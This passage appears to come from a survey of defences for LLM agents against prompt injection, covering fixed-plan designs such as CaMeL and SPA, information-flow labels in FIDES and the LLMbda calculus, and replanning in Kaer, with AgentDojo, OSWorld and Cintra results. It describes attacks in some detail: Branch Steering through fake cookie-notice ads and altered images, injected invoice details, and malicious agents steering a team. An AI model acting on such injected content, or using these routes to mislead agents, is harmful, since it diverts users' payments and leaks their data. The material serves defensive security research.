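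A tighter plan helps against harmful arguments when it fixes the arguments as well as the calls, as with the boss's address in the schedule email. When the planner can't know a value in advance, a policy can limit it to a trusted list, such as the user's known billers. That doesn't work for a first invoice from a new supplier, because the invoice may be the only source for the account number. Labels that record where each value came from can block payment of a fraudulent invoice, but they would also block payment of a legitimate one.

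Plans depend on values of this kind more often in some tasks than in others. Foerster and colleagues counted the links in which one call uses the result of an earlier one. Plans for the office-style tasks in AgentDojo averaged 1.2 links for about five tool calls, so most calls used nothing from an earlier call. Plans for operating a computer through its screen averaged 21.4 links for about 41 calls. The count doesn't show what each link carries, though, and a single link is enough for an attack if it carries the account number for a payment.

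### Branch Steering

An attacker can also exploit conditions in a plan, because what the agent observes can decide which branch runs. In Dongol's support desk example, the quarantined model's yes or no determined the branch, as the login variable did in the SSH server.

Foerster and colleagues named this kind of attack Branch Steering and studied it in agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. In their design, a quarantined model reports what is on the screen and where, and the interpreter uses these reports to choose a branch or decide where to click. On average, about 24 of the 40 branches in a plan depended on a quarantined model's output, compared with about two of four in AgentDojo plans.

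The researchers deliberately assumed a worst case, in which the attacker controls part of a web page, such as an advertisement, knows the user's task and can roughly predict the plan. Parts of a plan are easy to guess, though. Many websites open with a cookie notice, so most plans for browsing the web include steps for closing one. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. In another, small changes to an image caused the quarantined model to pick the wrong link and give a plausible reason for its choice.

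They then tested two redundancy checks, which compare the model's report with a second source. One had another model compare the report with the page's underlying structure. The other added a model from a different company, which looked at the screenshot independently.

| Check | Flagged fake cookie notices | False alarms on honest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Page structure | 6 of 10 runs | 4 of 17 |
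| Page structure and a second look at the screenshot | 5 of 10 runs | 3 of 17 |

The two rows don't show which check is better, because the second faced a more advanced version of the attack. With only ten runs, the true detection rate behind a result of 6 out of 10 could also plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. Even so, neither check came close to stopping the attack reliably. The altered image got past both, even when the researchers set the stronger one to accept many false alarms. They relied on access to the internals of the small open model they were attacking, which an attacker wouldn't have with a closed model. But they also recommend running an open model locally for this job, to keep the user's screen private, and an attacker can download the same model.

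With either check on, three of the eight browser tasks set off a false alarm, nearly always because a checking model mistook a real cookie notice for a fake one. This happened even though the researchers had told the checks to look only for fake notices in advertisements. Foerster and colleagues report that checks covering more kinds of attack would stop considerably more legitimate work. The basic design processed 1.88 times as much text as an unprotected agent, and adding the stronger check raised this to 6.57 times.

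The researchers still see a large benefit in the fixed plan, because Branch Steering can only misuse actions that the plan already contains. They rank what an attacker could achieve by what the plan would have to include:

| Attacker's goal | What the plan must contain | False reports needed |
|---|---|---|
| Send the agent to the attacker's site | A routine step, such as closing a cookie notice | One |
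| Make the user's task fail | Any search for something on the screen | One |
| Transfer money or submit a form | A step that does the same kind of thing | At least two that agree |
| Send out private data | One step that reads data and another that sends it | At least two |
| Run an action that isn't in the plan | Not possible | Not possible |

To divert a payment, for example, the attacker would have to mislead the model about both the recipient and the confirm button while the user is logged in to the bank, and the user's task would have to involve a payment. Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary programs, where a strict graph limited attackers far more in nginx than in smbclient.

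The ranking is based on reasoning about the structure of plans. The experiments tested misdirected clicks but not attempts to divert a payment. Limiting an agent to actions already in its plan also restricts a computer-use agent less than it restricts an agent with named tools. An email tool can only send email, but a click might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on where it lands. For the same reason, policies that work for named tools are hard to apply to clicks.

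Narrower searches in the plan can help against Branch Steering. Some of the fake notices failed because the plan happened to search only for buttons, and the attacker couldn't put a real button in that type of advertisement. Foerster and colleagues suggest restricting searches in this way as a future defence. At the support desk, the remedy was to compare the credential in ordinary code, so that the branch didn't depend on a model's judgment. Removing branches would also give an attacker fewer to choose from, but computer-use plans need their fallbacks, and a version with about 11 branches per plan completed far fewer tasks.

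### Biased judgments

An attacker may not need to change a call or a branch if the user wants the agent's opinion. A scientific paper that praises its own quality, for example, may get too favourable a review from an agent that makes no unusual tool calls. This violates judgment integrity, the property that *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* writes as

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

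Here J is the agent's decision, q the user's request, d the untrusted data and δ the material someone adds to it. The equation has to hold for every addition that is irrelevant to the task, meaning one that wouldn't change a correct reasoner's answer. An agent that gives the paper 6 out of 10 without the boast and 8 with it violates judgment integrity. If the addition is a new experiment that improves the paper, the score may rise.

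The paper assesses eleven defences and finds that none fully enforces this property. Five offer partial protection, mainly by detecting or removing injected instructions, which helps only when an instruction caused the bias. The other six, including CaMeL, don't address it. Training can make a model more resistant to injected instructions, but it gives no guarantee about the model's judgments.

Judgments are harder to protect than tool calls because they have to be based on the untrusted data. A planner can choose tools without seeing a calendar entry, but a model has to read a manuscript to review it, so isolating the model from the text can't be used to prevent the bias. The paper therefore describes judgment integrity as the least developed of its four properties and leaves stronger guarantees as an open problem.

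It also answers the objection that the property is too vague to be useful. It concedes that judgment is harder to define formally than tool calls, but argues that naming the property at least exposes a gap in existing defences. That seems a fair defence of the definition as a goal, but the definition is harder to use as a test. Language models can score the same paper differently on different days, so a tester would have to compare averages over many runs. A tester also can't try every possible addition, so a test can show that an agent violates the property but can't prove that the agent satisfies it.

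The definition also leaves out some manipulation, because it covers only irrelevant additions and a lie can be relevant. Suppose a seller posts a fake review claiming that a laptop's battery lasts 20 hours. Battery life matters to the choice, so even a careful shopper who couldn't check the claim might rank the laptop higher. The paper lists planted product reviews among its examples of manipulated judgment, but the equation clearly applies only to reviews that add empty praise.

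A tighter plan does not make a model's judgments more reliable. The interpreter can guarantee that the agent reads a paper, asks a model for a score and shows that score to the user, but the score can still be wrong. The plan can only limit what a biased judgment affects, for example by having a separate model score each CV. Often, though, the task requires the judgment to determine what happens next. If an inflated rating leads the agent to book a particular hotel, the agent still makes exactly the call that the planner wrote.

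## Labelling data so that a fixed plan cannot misuse it

A fixed plan determines which tools an agent calls, but an attacker can still supply values for those calls, such as the account number on an invoice. Information-flow control addresses this by attaching a label to each piece of data, updating the labels as the agent copies and combines data, and blocking any use that a policy forbids. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics behind this for ordinary programs in 1976.

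### Labels for secrecy and trust

A label usually has two parts. The secrecy part records who may learn the data, and the trust part records whether an outsider could have influenced it. The two are independent. A page on the open web is public and untrusted, a record in a company's own database may be private and trusted, and an email from a stranger is often private and untrusted.

When an agent combines several values, the result is as secret as its most secret input and no more trusted than its least trusted one. If an agent summarises a private, trusted report together with a public, untrusted web page, the summary is private and untrusted.

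Labels can also list the people who may read a document. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. If the labels instead list who could have written each document, the summary's label lists all four, because any of them could have influenced the summary.

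### SPA's flow rule

Girrens and Wang give every value x in SPA a label (C(x), I(x)), where C is its secrecy class and I its trust class. They write a ⊑ b when class a is at or below class b. A result that depends on x and y gets the label

(C(x) ⊔ C(y), I(x) ⊓ I(y)),

where ⊔ gives the lowest class at or above both inputs and ⊓ gives the highest class at or below both. A value may pass from a source s to a destination d only if

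C(s) ⊑ C(d) and I(d) ⊑ I(s).

Data may flow from a source to a destination only if the destination is cleared for data as secret as the source's and the source is at least as trustworthy as the destination requires. The secrecy condition comes from Bell and LaPadula's security model and the trust condition from Biba's, both developed in the 1970s.

For each tool, the deployer sets the most secret data it may receive, the least trusted data it accepts, and a minimum label for what it returns. The output needs its own label because a harmless query can return harmful data. For example, a mailbox search takes a trusted search term from the user and returns emails from strangers.

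Values that the planner writes into the plan get the label of the user's request. An answer from the quarantined model gets the combined label of everything the model read, so a summary of an untrusted email is untrusted too. Otherwise an attacker could turn untrusted text into a trusted value by having a model rephrase it.

### Rejecting the invoice payment

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice that a supplier, Acme, has sent by email. The deployer has labelled email as private and untrusted, and the payment tool accepts private data but requires trusted input. The checker goes through the plan as follows:

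| Planned step | Label of the result | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Find Acme's email | Private, untrusted | Passes |
| Have the quarantined model extract the account number and amount | Private, untrusted | Passes |
| Pay that amount to that account | None, because the step never runs | Fails |

The payment meets the secrecy condition but fails the trust condition, because trusted ⊑ untrusted is false. SPA rejects the whole plan before its interpreter runs any step, including fetching the email. The checker needs only the labels, which it can compute from the plan and the deployer's settings.

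If the user had typed the account number and amount into the request, both would be trusted and the payment would pass. If the user had typed only the account number, the plan would still fail, because SPA compares the combined label of all the call's inputs with the tool's policy, so one untrusted argument blocks the call. For the same reason, a rule meant to protect the recipient's address in the schedule email also blocks calendar entries in the body.

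Splitting the task over two days doesn't get around the rule. The agent is allowed to fetch the invoice and save its details on Monday, because none of Monday's steps requires trusted data. SPA saves the label with the details and restores it when Tuesday's plan loads them, so the checker rejects the payment.

SPA is more lenient about what it shows the user. If a message contains an item that the policy doesn't allow on screen, SPA blanks out that item and delivers the rest.

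### Branches and loops

Untrusted data can also decide which branch of a plan runs, as in Branch Steering. Suppose the user says "if Acme has written to say the work is finished, pay £500 to the account below; otherwise send them a reminder". The account and the amount are trusted, but anyone who can send a convincing email can trigger the payment.

SPA covers this with a label for the plan's current position, traditionally called the program-counter label and written pc. It starts as the label of the user's request. Inside a condition, SPA combines it with the label of the data being tested, and then treats it as an extra input to every step there. The label that SPA checks for a step with inputs x₁ to xₙ is

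pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ),

where λ(x) is the full label of x, and ⊔ here combines both parts of the labels by the rule above. In the Acme plan, pc becomes untrusted inside the condition, so the payment fails the check even though its own arguments are trusted. The reminder inherits the same label, because the checker can't know in advance which branch will run.

Anything done inside a loop takes on the label of the collection being looped over. If a plan sends a notice to everyone found in a mailbox search, the notice therefore counts as untrusted, even if its text is fixed.

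Software that tracks labels only while a program runs can miss flows of this kind. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports such a gap in CaMeL. When a branch that depends on a secret changes a variable, CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if that branch runs. If the branch doesn't run, the variable remains public, but its unchanged value reveals the result of the test on the secret. SPA's checker examines both branches, and its plan language doesn't let a branch change a variable defined outside it.

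Garby and colleagues found another gap around CaMeL's interpreter. When a program fails, ordinary code that doesn't track labels starts another attempt. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so the outcome can reveal one bit of it. Repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

### Checking labels during the task

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, does not need a complete plan. Its planner chooses one call at a time, and the system checks the labels just before each call runs. The planner's prompt also has a label. In an ordinary agent with such labels, reading one untrusted email would make the prompt untrusted, and the agent could no longer take any action that requires trust.

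FIDES avoids much of this by storing a result in a variable whenever reading it would lower the prompt's trust level. It can do this field by field, so the planner might see when an email arrived but only a variable name in place of its text. The planner can still read a variable's contents, but the prompt is untrusted from then on.

A policy in FIDES can also set different rules for different arguments. For a message, it can require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted body, which would let the schedule email through. Another policy allows a message only if all its recipients may read the data in it.

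SPA can reject a bad plan before any call runs, whereas FIDES may find a problem only after earlier calls have taken effect. However, FIDES can use the labels of the actual data, and its planner can try something else when the system blocks a call.

FIDES does not track what an outsider can learn from the agent's choices. If an agent writes to a landlord only when the user's bank balance is low, the landlord learns something about the balance even if the message doesn't mention it. Costa and colleagues chose to allow this, arguing that preventing it would essentially mean banning every call with publicly visible effects once the agent had called a tool that may read secrets.

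In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark behind many of the figures for these systems, simulates four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a separate set of attacker goals. In an attack run, AgentDojo injects an instruction into data that the agent will probably read. A program then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

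Girrens and Wang ran all 97 tasks without attacks, followed by 949 attack runs. They used a small model, gpt-5.4-nano, as both the planner and the quarantined model. In the attack runs, the attacker knew which tools the goal required.

| SPA | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan only | 53.0% | 54.7% | 0.4% |
| Fixed plan and label checks | 29.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% |

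The 0.4% is four runs, all on the same banking task. In each, the quarantined model passed on injected content that ended up in a sensitive call, leading to an unauthorised transfer in three runs and a password change in the other. The label checks stopped all four, but they also rejected about 53% of all runs, usually for the same reason as the invoice payment. About 37% of runs reached execution with the checks, compared with 81% without them.

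Utility fell by 25 percentage points on workspace tasks, 28.6 on Slack and 35 on travel, but only 6.25 on banking. The banking score may be too high, because Girrens and Wang found that AgentDojo can count five of the 16 banking tasks as complete even when the agent has done nothing.

Labels added very little measured security and had large drawbacks, because the fixed plan already blocked most attacks. Garby and colleagues paired user tasks with attacks in the banking setting and found that in 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool call or a file that a plan for the user's task would never include. For example, an attacker cannot trigger a transfer if the plan only summarises recent payments.

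The benchmark can't show exactly how much protection the plan provides, because Girrens and Wang did not run an ordinary agent with the same model. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that CaMeL with its policies switched off and the paper's own system both resisted all 105 attacks on the Slack tasks. CaMeL's result fits the idea that a fixed plan provides most of the protection, but the paper's own system lets a model that has read untrusted data request tools. Some current models may simply ignore these particular injections.

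With an older model, GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues found a clearer difference. An ordinary agent carried out 152 injections, FIDES without its policy checks carried out 21, and FIDES with the checks carried out none. The zero is partly a product of the set-up, because the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. A company has to choose its labels without such a list. The checks also had a cost in these tests:

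| Tasks completed without attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted data let the agent complete some tasks that the policies would otherwise have blocked, except in travel. There, the policies allowed most calls anyway, and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables that held the hidden data. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%. SPA might also complete more tasks with a better planner, since some of its plans were incomplete or wrong. A better planner would not help when the task requires the agent to act on untrusted data.

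### Requests spread over several turns

AgentDojo normally resets the agent after each request, so it can't test whether an attack survives in memory. Girrens and Wang therefore split each of the 97 tasks into two to five requests. In one task, the user first asks the agent to find a networking event in the calendar and later asks for the email addresses of the people invited.

SPA normally hides saved contents from the planner, but for comparison the researchers also tested a version that shows them.

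| SPA over several requests | Utility without attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Saved contents visible, no label checks | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Saved contents hidden, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Saved contents hidden, label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Hiding the contents did little harm. When a later request needed a result saved by an earlier one, its plan loaded that result 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. The attack success rate of 0.2% is two of 949 runs. Girrens and Wang report two travel runs that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan, so the true rate is probably zero.

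These results provide little evidence about delayed attacks. The injections came from the original benchmark, whose attackers want the agent to act immediately, and few of them got into a later plan even when the planner could see everything. The test included no attacks designed to stay in memory until a later request makes them useful, like the false account number on Monday's invoice.

### Endorsement

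Labels tend to become more restrictive as a task goes on, because combining data can add secrecy or remove trust but never the reverse. Researchers call this label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it in teams of agents working on more than 9,000 artificial tasks. Each agent that received secret data treated everything it did afterwards as secret. Labels spread less when agents talked directly instead of through a coordinator, and when only a few agents held all the sensitive tools. But even the best arrangement left many calls under the secret label. The simulation used no language models and counted restricted calls, not failed tasks, so it does not measure how much work an actual team would lose.

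Finer labels help to some extent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests recording how much information an output carries about each source, rather than just whether it carries any. This is hard because a model mixes text from all its sources as it writes.

The other remedy is endorsement, which means deliberately treating an untrusted value as trusted, usually after a check. SPA does not support endorsement, and Girrens and Wang suggest adding it for particular uses only. The equivalent for secrecy, deliberately releasing a secret, is called declassification.

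One kind of check limits the value to a short list. Suppose an agent reads an email and files it under one of eight categories. An attacker can influence which category the agent picks, but that choice conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, too few to carry an instruction. FIDES can record the type of an answer in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted email but refuse free text. Even a short answer can do harm, as when a single wrong yes at Dongol's support desk released a customer's order details.

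A person can also endorse data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* gives the example of an email with a to-do list of ten items, each of which needs a sensitive call. If the user endorses the email, the agent can carry out all ten without separate approval for each call. But the user then takes responsibility for the whole list, including any item an attacker may have added. The paper's system has no equivalent for secrets, because whether to release one depends too much on the situation.

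### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, that makes every endorsement explicit. Each value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. A program can prompt the model for code and then run it, and the labels carry over.

They proved that every program in the language without endorsement satisfies a form of noninterference that covers trust as well as secrecy, so untrusted data can't affect a trusted result. Because a model's answers can vary randomly, the definition compares the probabilities of different outcomes. It allows a secret to affect whether a program finishes, for example when a check stops it.

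More exactly, take two starting points that look the same to an observer, and let μ and ν give the probabilities of what that observer sees at the end. Their totals can be less than 1, since some runs never finish. The theorem guarantees a third distribution ω, also with a total of at most 1, such that

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every outcome q.

The statistical distance between μ and ν, half the sum of their absolute differences over all outcomes, is therefore at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. If 10% of runs from one starting point and 20% from the other fail to finish, the distance is at most 15%. If every run finishes, the two distributions are identical.

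Endorsement breaks the trust guarantee by design, but Garby and colleagues proved that it preserves the secrecy guarantee. An endorsed value gets a new trust label but keeps its old secrecy label, so endorsing it cannot release a secret, whatever the attacker writes. They checked their proofs, which cover the interpreter that runs the agents, with the proof assistant Lean. The guarantee still depends on developers labelling data sources correctly and putting checks in front of sensitive tools.

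### Attacks through endorsed data

To test the language, Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori. It writes its plan as a program, tests it in a simulated copy of the environment until it works, and then runs it in the real one. The planner can include endorsements, but must write them before the agent reads any real data. The researchers ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and 144 attack pairs three times with each model, and ran CaMeL for comparison. Some of CaMeL's attack runs did not finish.

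| Agent | Model | Utility without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
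| CaMeL without policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

Endorsement appears to recover about ten percentage points of utility, but with only 16 tasks, the margin of error on each utility figure is around plus or minus 20 points. The reason for the difference is clearer than its size, because three of the tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on its contents, and no plan can do that under these labels without endorsing them.

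Both successful attacks on Randori involved this kind of task. The user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the contents with a different payment request. The plan endorsed the file, so the payment tool accepted the attacker's details and the money went to the wrong place. The theorem about secrecy still held, because no secret leaked. Without endorsement, the labels block this attack, but they also block the honest payment. Garby and colleagues think labels cannot solve such cases, because an agent could refuse only by judging that the text looks suspicious. CaMeL's developers also exclude these cases from the attacks they defend against.

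An open-ended request can also lead to a plan that fixes almost nothing in advance. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two of the CaMeL runs without policy checks, the planner wrote a program that went through the file and called whichever tool each instruction required. The program never changed after the agent read the file, but it let the attacker choose the tool calls.

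## Changing the plan when the task turns out differently

When a plan is written, there is no way to know that the calendar service will be down or that the boss's address has changed. SPA ends the request when something like this happens. Most agent frameworks plan again instead, and Del Rosario and colleagues describe the usual loop. After each step, a model receives the user's objective, the original plan and the outcome of every step so far. It then decides whether to continue, write a new plan or finish. This lets the agent recover from accidents, but the outcomes include any text that the tools returned, so an instruction planted in a calendar entry can affect any plan after the first.

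*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is hard to avoid. A system could plan in advance for every agent a task might need and every step that might fail, but a plan that permits so much restricts very little. Designers of control-flow integrity (CFI) had a similar problem when they permitted extra destinations so that programs wouldn't stop in normal use. The system could instead write new rules at each step based on the results so far, but it would then choose its actions much as an ordinary agent does, and hostile text in those results could change the rules.

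### Fallbacks written in advance

An agent can avoid some replanning if its original plan includes alternatives, such as a second tool to try when the first fails. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend this for critical tasks, reserving full replanning for unforeseen problems. Listing the alternatives is manageable when a tool can fail in only a few ways, but much harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen.

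Foerster and colleagues built CaMeL-NOVA, a version of CaMeL, for this harder case. NOVA stands for "Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action", and the planner's instructions tell it to repeat the same three moves throughout the program it writes in advance:

1. **Observe.** The program has a quarantined model describe the screen, or reads the text of the page.
2. **Verify.** It sends the description to a quarantined model together with a guess, such as "we are viewing a website in a browser". The model answers that the guess is right, wrong or uncertain, and the interpreter picks a branch accordingly.
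3. **Act.** It looks for a button or a text box, clicks or types, and checks whether the screen changed.

One test task is to browse "the natural products database", with no mention that drugs.com is already on the screen. GPT-5's plan first checks whether the screen shows a website, an empty browser tab or the desktop. If it shows a website, the program uses the site's search box, and searches the wider web only if the results look irrelevant. If it shows the desktop, the program looks for a browser icon, and opens the application launcher if it can't find one. The plan also looks for cookie notices, with four descriptions of the button to click and two ways of finding it.

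The right page is still several menus down, and the planner has to guess the route. Planners were too quick to leave a site and search elsewhere, so the researchers advised them to explore the current site first, including its broader categories. They also put routines that most tasks need, such as closing cookie notices, into the planner's instructions, so the planner only has to work out what is specific to the task.

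This is why the computer-use plans average 41.1 tool calls, compared with 4.9 for CaMeL's AgentDojo plans. In the AgentDojo plans, 79.4% of branch conditions test only the program's own values, such as a loop counter, compared with 9.4% in the computer-use plans. Most of the other conditions in the computer-use plans depend on what a model detected on the screen or whether a click worked. Branch Steering exploits these screen-dependent choices.

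The fallbacks help. Foerster and colleagues compared NOVA with an earlier version that lacked the verification function and the navigation advice. They used 60 tasks that the unprotected agent had already completed. Given three attempts at each task, the earlier version completed 11 and NOVA completed 35. The earlier version could do short tasks, such as changing a font size, but in longer ones a single error usually ruined all the steps after it.

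### Checking the OSWorld scores

The reported improvement of up to 19% for small open models comes from tests with UI-TARS, a model with 7 billion parameters. Unprotected, it scored 24.4% on OSWorld, and with NOVA it scored 29.0%, which is 19% higher in relative terms. However, the first score allows one attempt at each task and the second allows three. Both also include 30 tasks that OSWorld can't check automatically and counts as successes by default. Leaving those tasks out and separating the attempts gives a different picture:

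| UI-TARS on OSWorld | Completed, of 339 checkable tasks | Score with the 30 default successes |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, one attempt | 60 (17.7%) | 24.4% |
| NOVA, one attempt | 51 (15.0%) | 22.0% |
| NOVA, up to two attempts | 70 (20.6%) | 27.1% |
| NOVA, up to three attempts | 77 (22.7%) | 29.0% |

With one attempt each, the protected agent therefore completed 15% fewer tasks than the unprotected one. The scores for several attempts also assume that someone can tell which attempt worked, so Foerster and colleagues call them an upper bound. They suggest that future systems could choose between plans or merge several into one. Each attempt in a benchmark can start afresh, but a user may not be able to start over after an agent submits the wrong form.

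The two systems also use different planners, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the plan. Unprotected UI-TARS plans for itself, whereas NOVA gives it a much stronger model as a planner. That may be why NOVA completed some tasks that UI-TARS alone could not, while failing others that UI-TARS alone could complete.

The claim that NOVA keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance is based on the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. The researchers ran these tasks again under NOVA, with Claude as the model that reads the screen. NOVA completed 62 of them (57%) in up to five attempts, but only 31 on the first. To save time and money, the researchers had also limited unprotected Claude to 15 steps per task. It scored 37.7% under that limit, compared with a published 58.1% when allowed 50 steps, so the 57% is relative to a weakened agent.

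Performance varied greatly with the kind of task. In three attempts, NOVA with UI-TARS completed 10 of 18 tasks in the code editor VS Code, but only 11 of 100 that involved several applications. Changing the planner affected results more than changing the model that read the screen. The number of tasks completed in five attempts ranged from 39 to 41 out of 60 across screen-reading models, and from 4 to 12 out of 17 across planners. GPT-5 was the best planner over five attempts, although it completed only three tasks on its first. Some other planners wrote nearly the same plan each time, so repeated attempts helped them little.

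All of these models date from 2025. Stronger planners should foresee more of what can go wrong, and Foerster and colleagues expect the design to improve as models do. But unprotected agents benefit from better models too, so the gap between protected and unprotected agents could widen or narrow.

Planning only once keeps the amount of text processed fairly low. NOVA processed 1.88 times as much text as the unprotected agent, whereas a version built on FIDES processed 29.6 times as much because it called the planner at every step with the full history. The FIDES version completed 40 of 60 tasks in five attempts, similar to the CaMeL version's 39.

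The FIDES version also needed an exception to its usual rule of hiding untrusted results. Its planner couldn't choose a next step without knowing whether a guess about the screen was right, so the researchers let it see yes-or-no answers. A planner could in principle reconstruct a hidden text by asking enough yes-or-no questions about it, so they limited the agent to 70 function calls per task and five uses of any one hidden value.

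### Reporting faults from a fixed list

Kaer, which several of ACE's designers worked on, also restricts the information the planner can receive, but does so to let it repair a failed plan. It is for teams of agents in which a planner divides a task among specialists, such as a web browser agent and a coding agent. Mallick and colleagues assume that any specialist may be malicious. When a specialist can't finish its part, the reason may be available only from that specialist, so the planner needs information from an agent it can't trust.

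The initial plan is a short sequence of subtasks with no provision for failure. Each subtask names an agent, the capabilities it may use, its instructions, and the earlier results it will receive. A gateway blocks any attempt to use other tools or models. If the agent fails, it must choose the reason from a fixed list, and the planner receives that reason as a failure template, which also suggests repairs. These are some of the conditions an agent can report:

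| Condition | What has happened | First repair suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint access denied | A tool or website refused the request, and trying again won't help | Name another route in the instructions |
| Capability not granted | The subtask needs a capability that the agent doesn't have | Change the agent's capabilities |
| Input artifact absent | A file or earlier result that the instructions mention is missing | Pass on the result from the subtask that produces it |
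| Information not found | The agent searched every source it could reach without success | Narrow the search or name another source |
| Budget exhausted | The agent ran out of time or tool calls with similar work left to do | Run the subtask again |

Agents can report twelve of the thirteen conditions, and the gateway reports the other when an agent doesn't reply in time. An agent may also write a free-text progress report, but the system shows it only to that same agent if it retries the subtask. The planner receives the task, its own plans and repairs, the list of agents and the conditions, but nothing that an agent wrote.

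An agent can report any combination of the twelve conditions but must report at least one, so it has at most 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 possible messages per failure. That is fewer than the 17,576 possible strings of three letters. Free text has no such limit, and one message can contain a full set of instructions. Repeated failures would give a malicious agent more combinations, but each failure uses up part of a fixed repair budget, and the task ends when the budget runs out.

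Suppose the planner in the schedule example has an email agent, which finds that the boss's address no longer works. The email agent can report "directive incorrect", meaning something in its instructions is wrong, but it can't tell the planner the new address. The planner can add a subtask for another agent to look up the address and pass the result to the email agent. Hostile text can't make the planner send a second email this way, but if an attacker has edited the address book, the schedule will still go to the wrong person.

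### Repairing the plan

The planner can change the plan only by combining seven operators:

| Operator | Effect |
|---|---|
| Re-execute | Runs a subtask again unchanged |
| Revise-directive | Gives a subtask new instructions |
| Rescope | Changes which capabilities a subtask may use |
| Reassign | Gives a subtask to another agent and sets its capabilities |
| Insert | Adds a subtask |
| Prune | Removes a subtask |
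| Rewire | Changes which earlier results a subtask receives |

None of these operators can alter a completed subtask or its result. They could still turn the rest of the plan into almost anything, so ordinary software checks every repaired plan before it runs. Each agent must offer the capabilities that the plan assigns to it, and the user's policy for the task must allow them. An agent's results may go only to agents that its own policy permits. Each result except the final one must be an input to a later subtask.

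If a repair needs a capability outside the user's policy, the system asks the user to authorise it. If a plan fails any other check, the planner is given the reason and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. Kaer's retries carry a risk, although they contain no text from the agents. SPA does not allow such retries.

### Testing Kaer on Cintra

Mallick and colleagues found no benchmark designed to require replanning, so they built one called Cintra. Each of its 14 tasks has an obstacle that isn't stated in the request. In one, an online shop limits how many prices a single visitor can retrieve. In another, fixing each error in a program reveals the next. A third requires a revenue figure that appears only on a web page for investors.

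The benchmark also has 14 attacker goals, such as making the team delete a database collection, leave out a necessary agent or stop early with a wrong answer. The malicious agent is always the one that reads files. The benchmark pairs each goal with every task that has the necessary agents and resources, giving 164 pairs. Each system and model went through 820 attack trials, five per pair, and 70 trials without attacks.

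The evaluation compared Kaer with two other systems. Magentic-One has no defence. Its coordinating model reads every reply, chooses the next agent and writes that agent's instructions. ControlValve adds two checks to Magentic-One, both drawn up from the request before any agent runs. One is a control-flow policy that specifies which agents may run and how they may communicate. The other is a set of rules, written by a language model, for the instructions each agent may receive. If a call fails a check, ControlValve can choose a different agent, but only one the original policy allows.

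The researchers also tested ControlValve without its rules and tested a version of Kaer in which agents explain failures to the planner in free text. In the table, utility is measured without attacks, and security is the share of attack trials in which the attacker failed.

| System | gpt-5.6-sol: utility | gpt-5.6-sol: security | gpt-5.6-terra: utility | gpt-5.6-terra: security | deepseek-v4-pro: utility | deepseek-v4-pro: security |
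|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 64.3% | 92.3% | 65.7% | 88.0% | 41.4% | 79.9% |
| Kaer with free text | 74.3% | 75.7% | 60.0% | 76.3% | 51.4% | 72.3% |
| ControlValve | 54.3% | 69.8% | 34.3% | 80.4% | 54.3% | 78.7% |
| ControlValve without rules | 75.7% | 42.2% | 68.6% | 59.1% | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Magentic-One | 91.4% | 35.0% | 78.6% | 47.8% | 84.3% | 50.1% |

Kaer was the most secure system on all three models, and on the two GPT models it also completed more tasks than ControlValve. But on deepseek-v4-pro it completed the fewest tasks of any system, and attackers succeeded 165 times against it and 175 times against ControlValve, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

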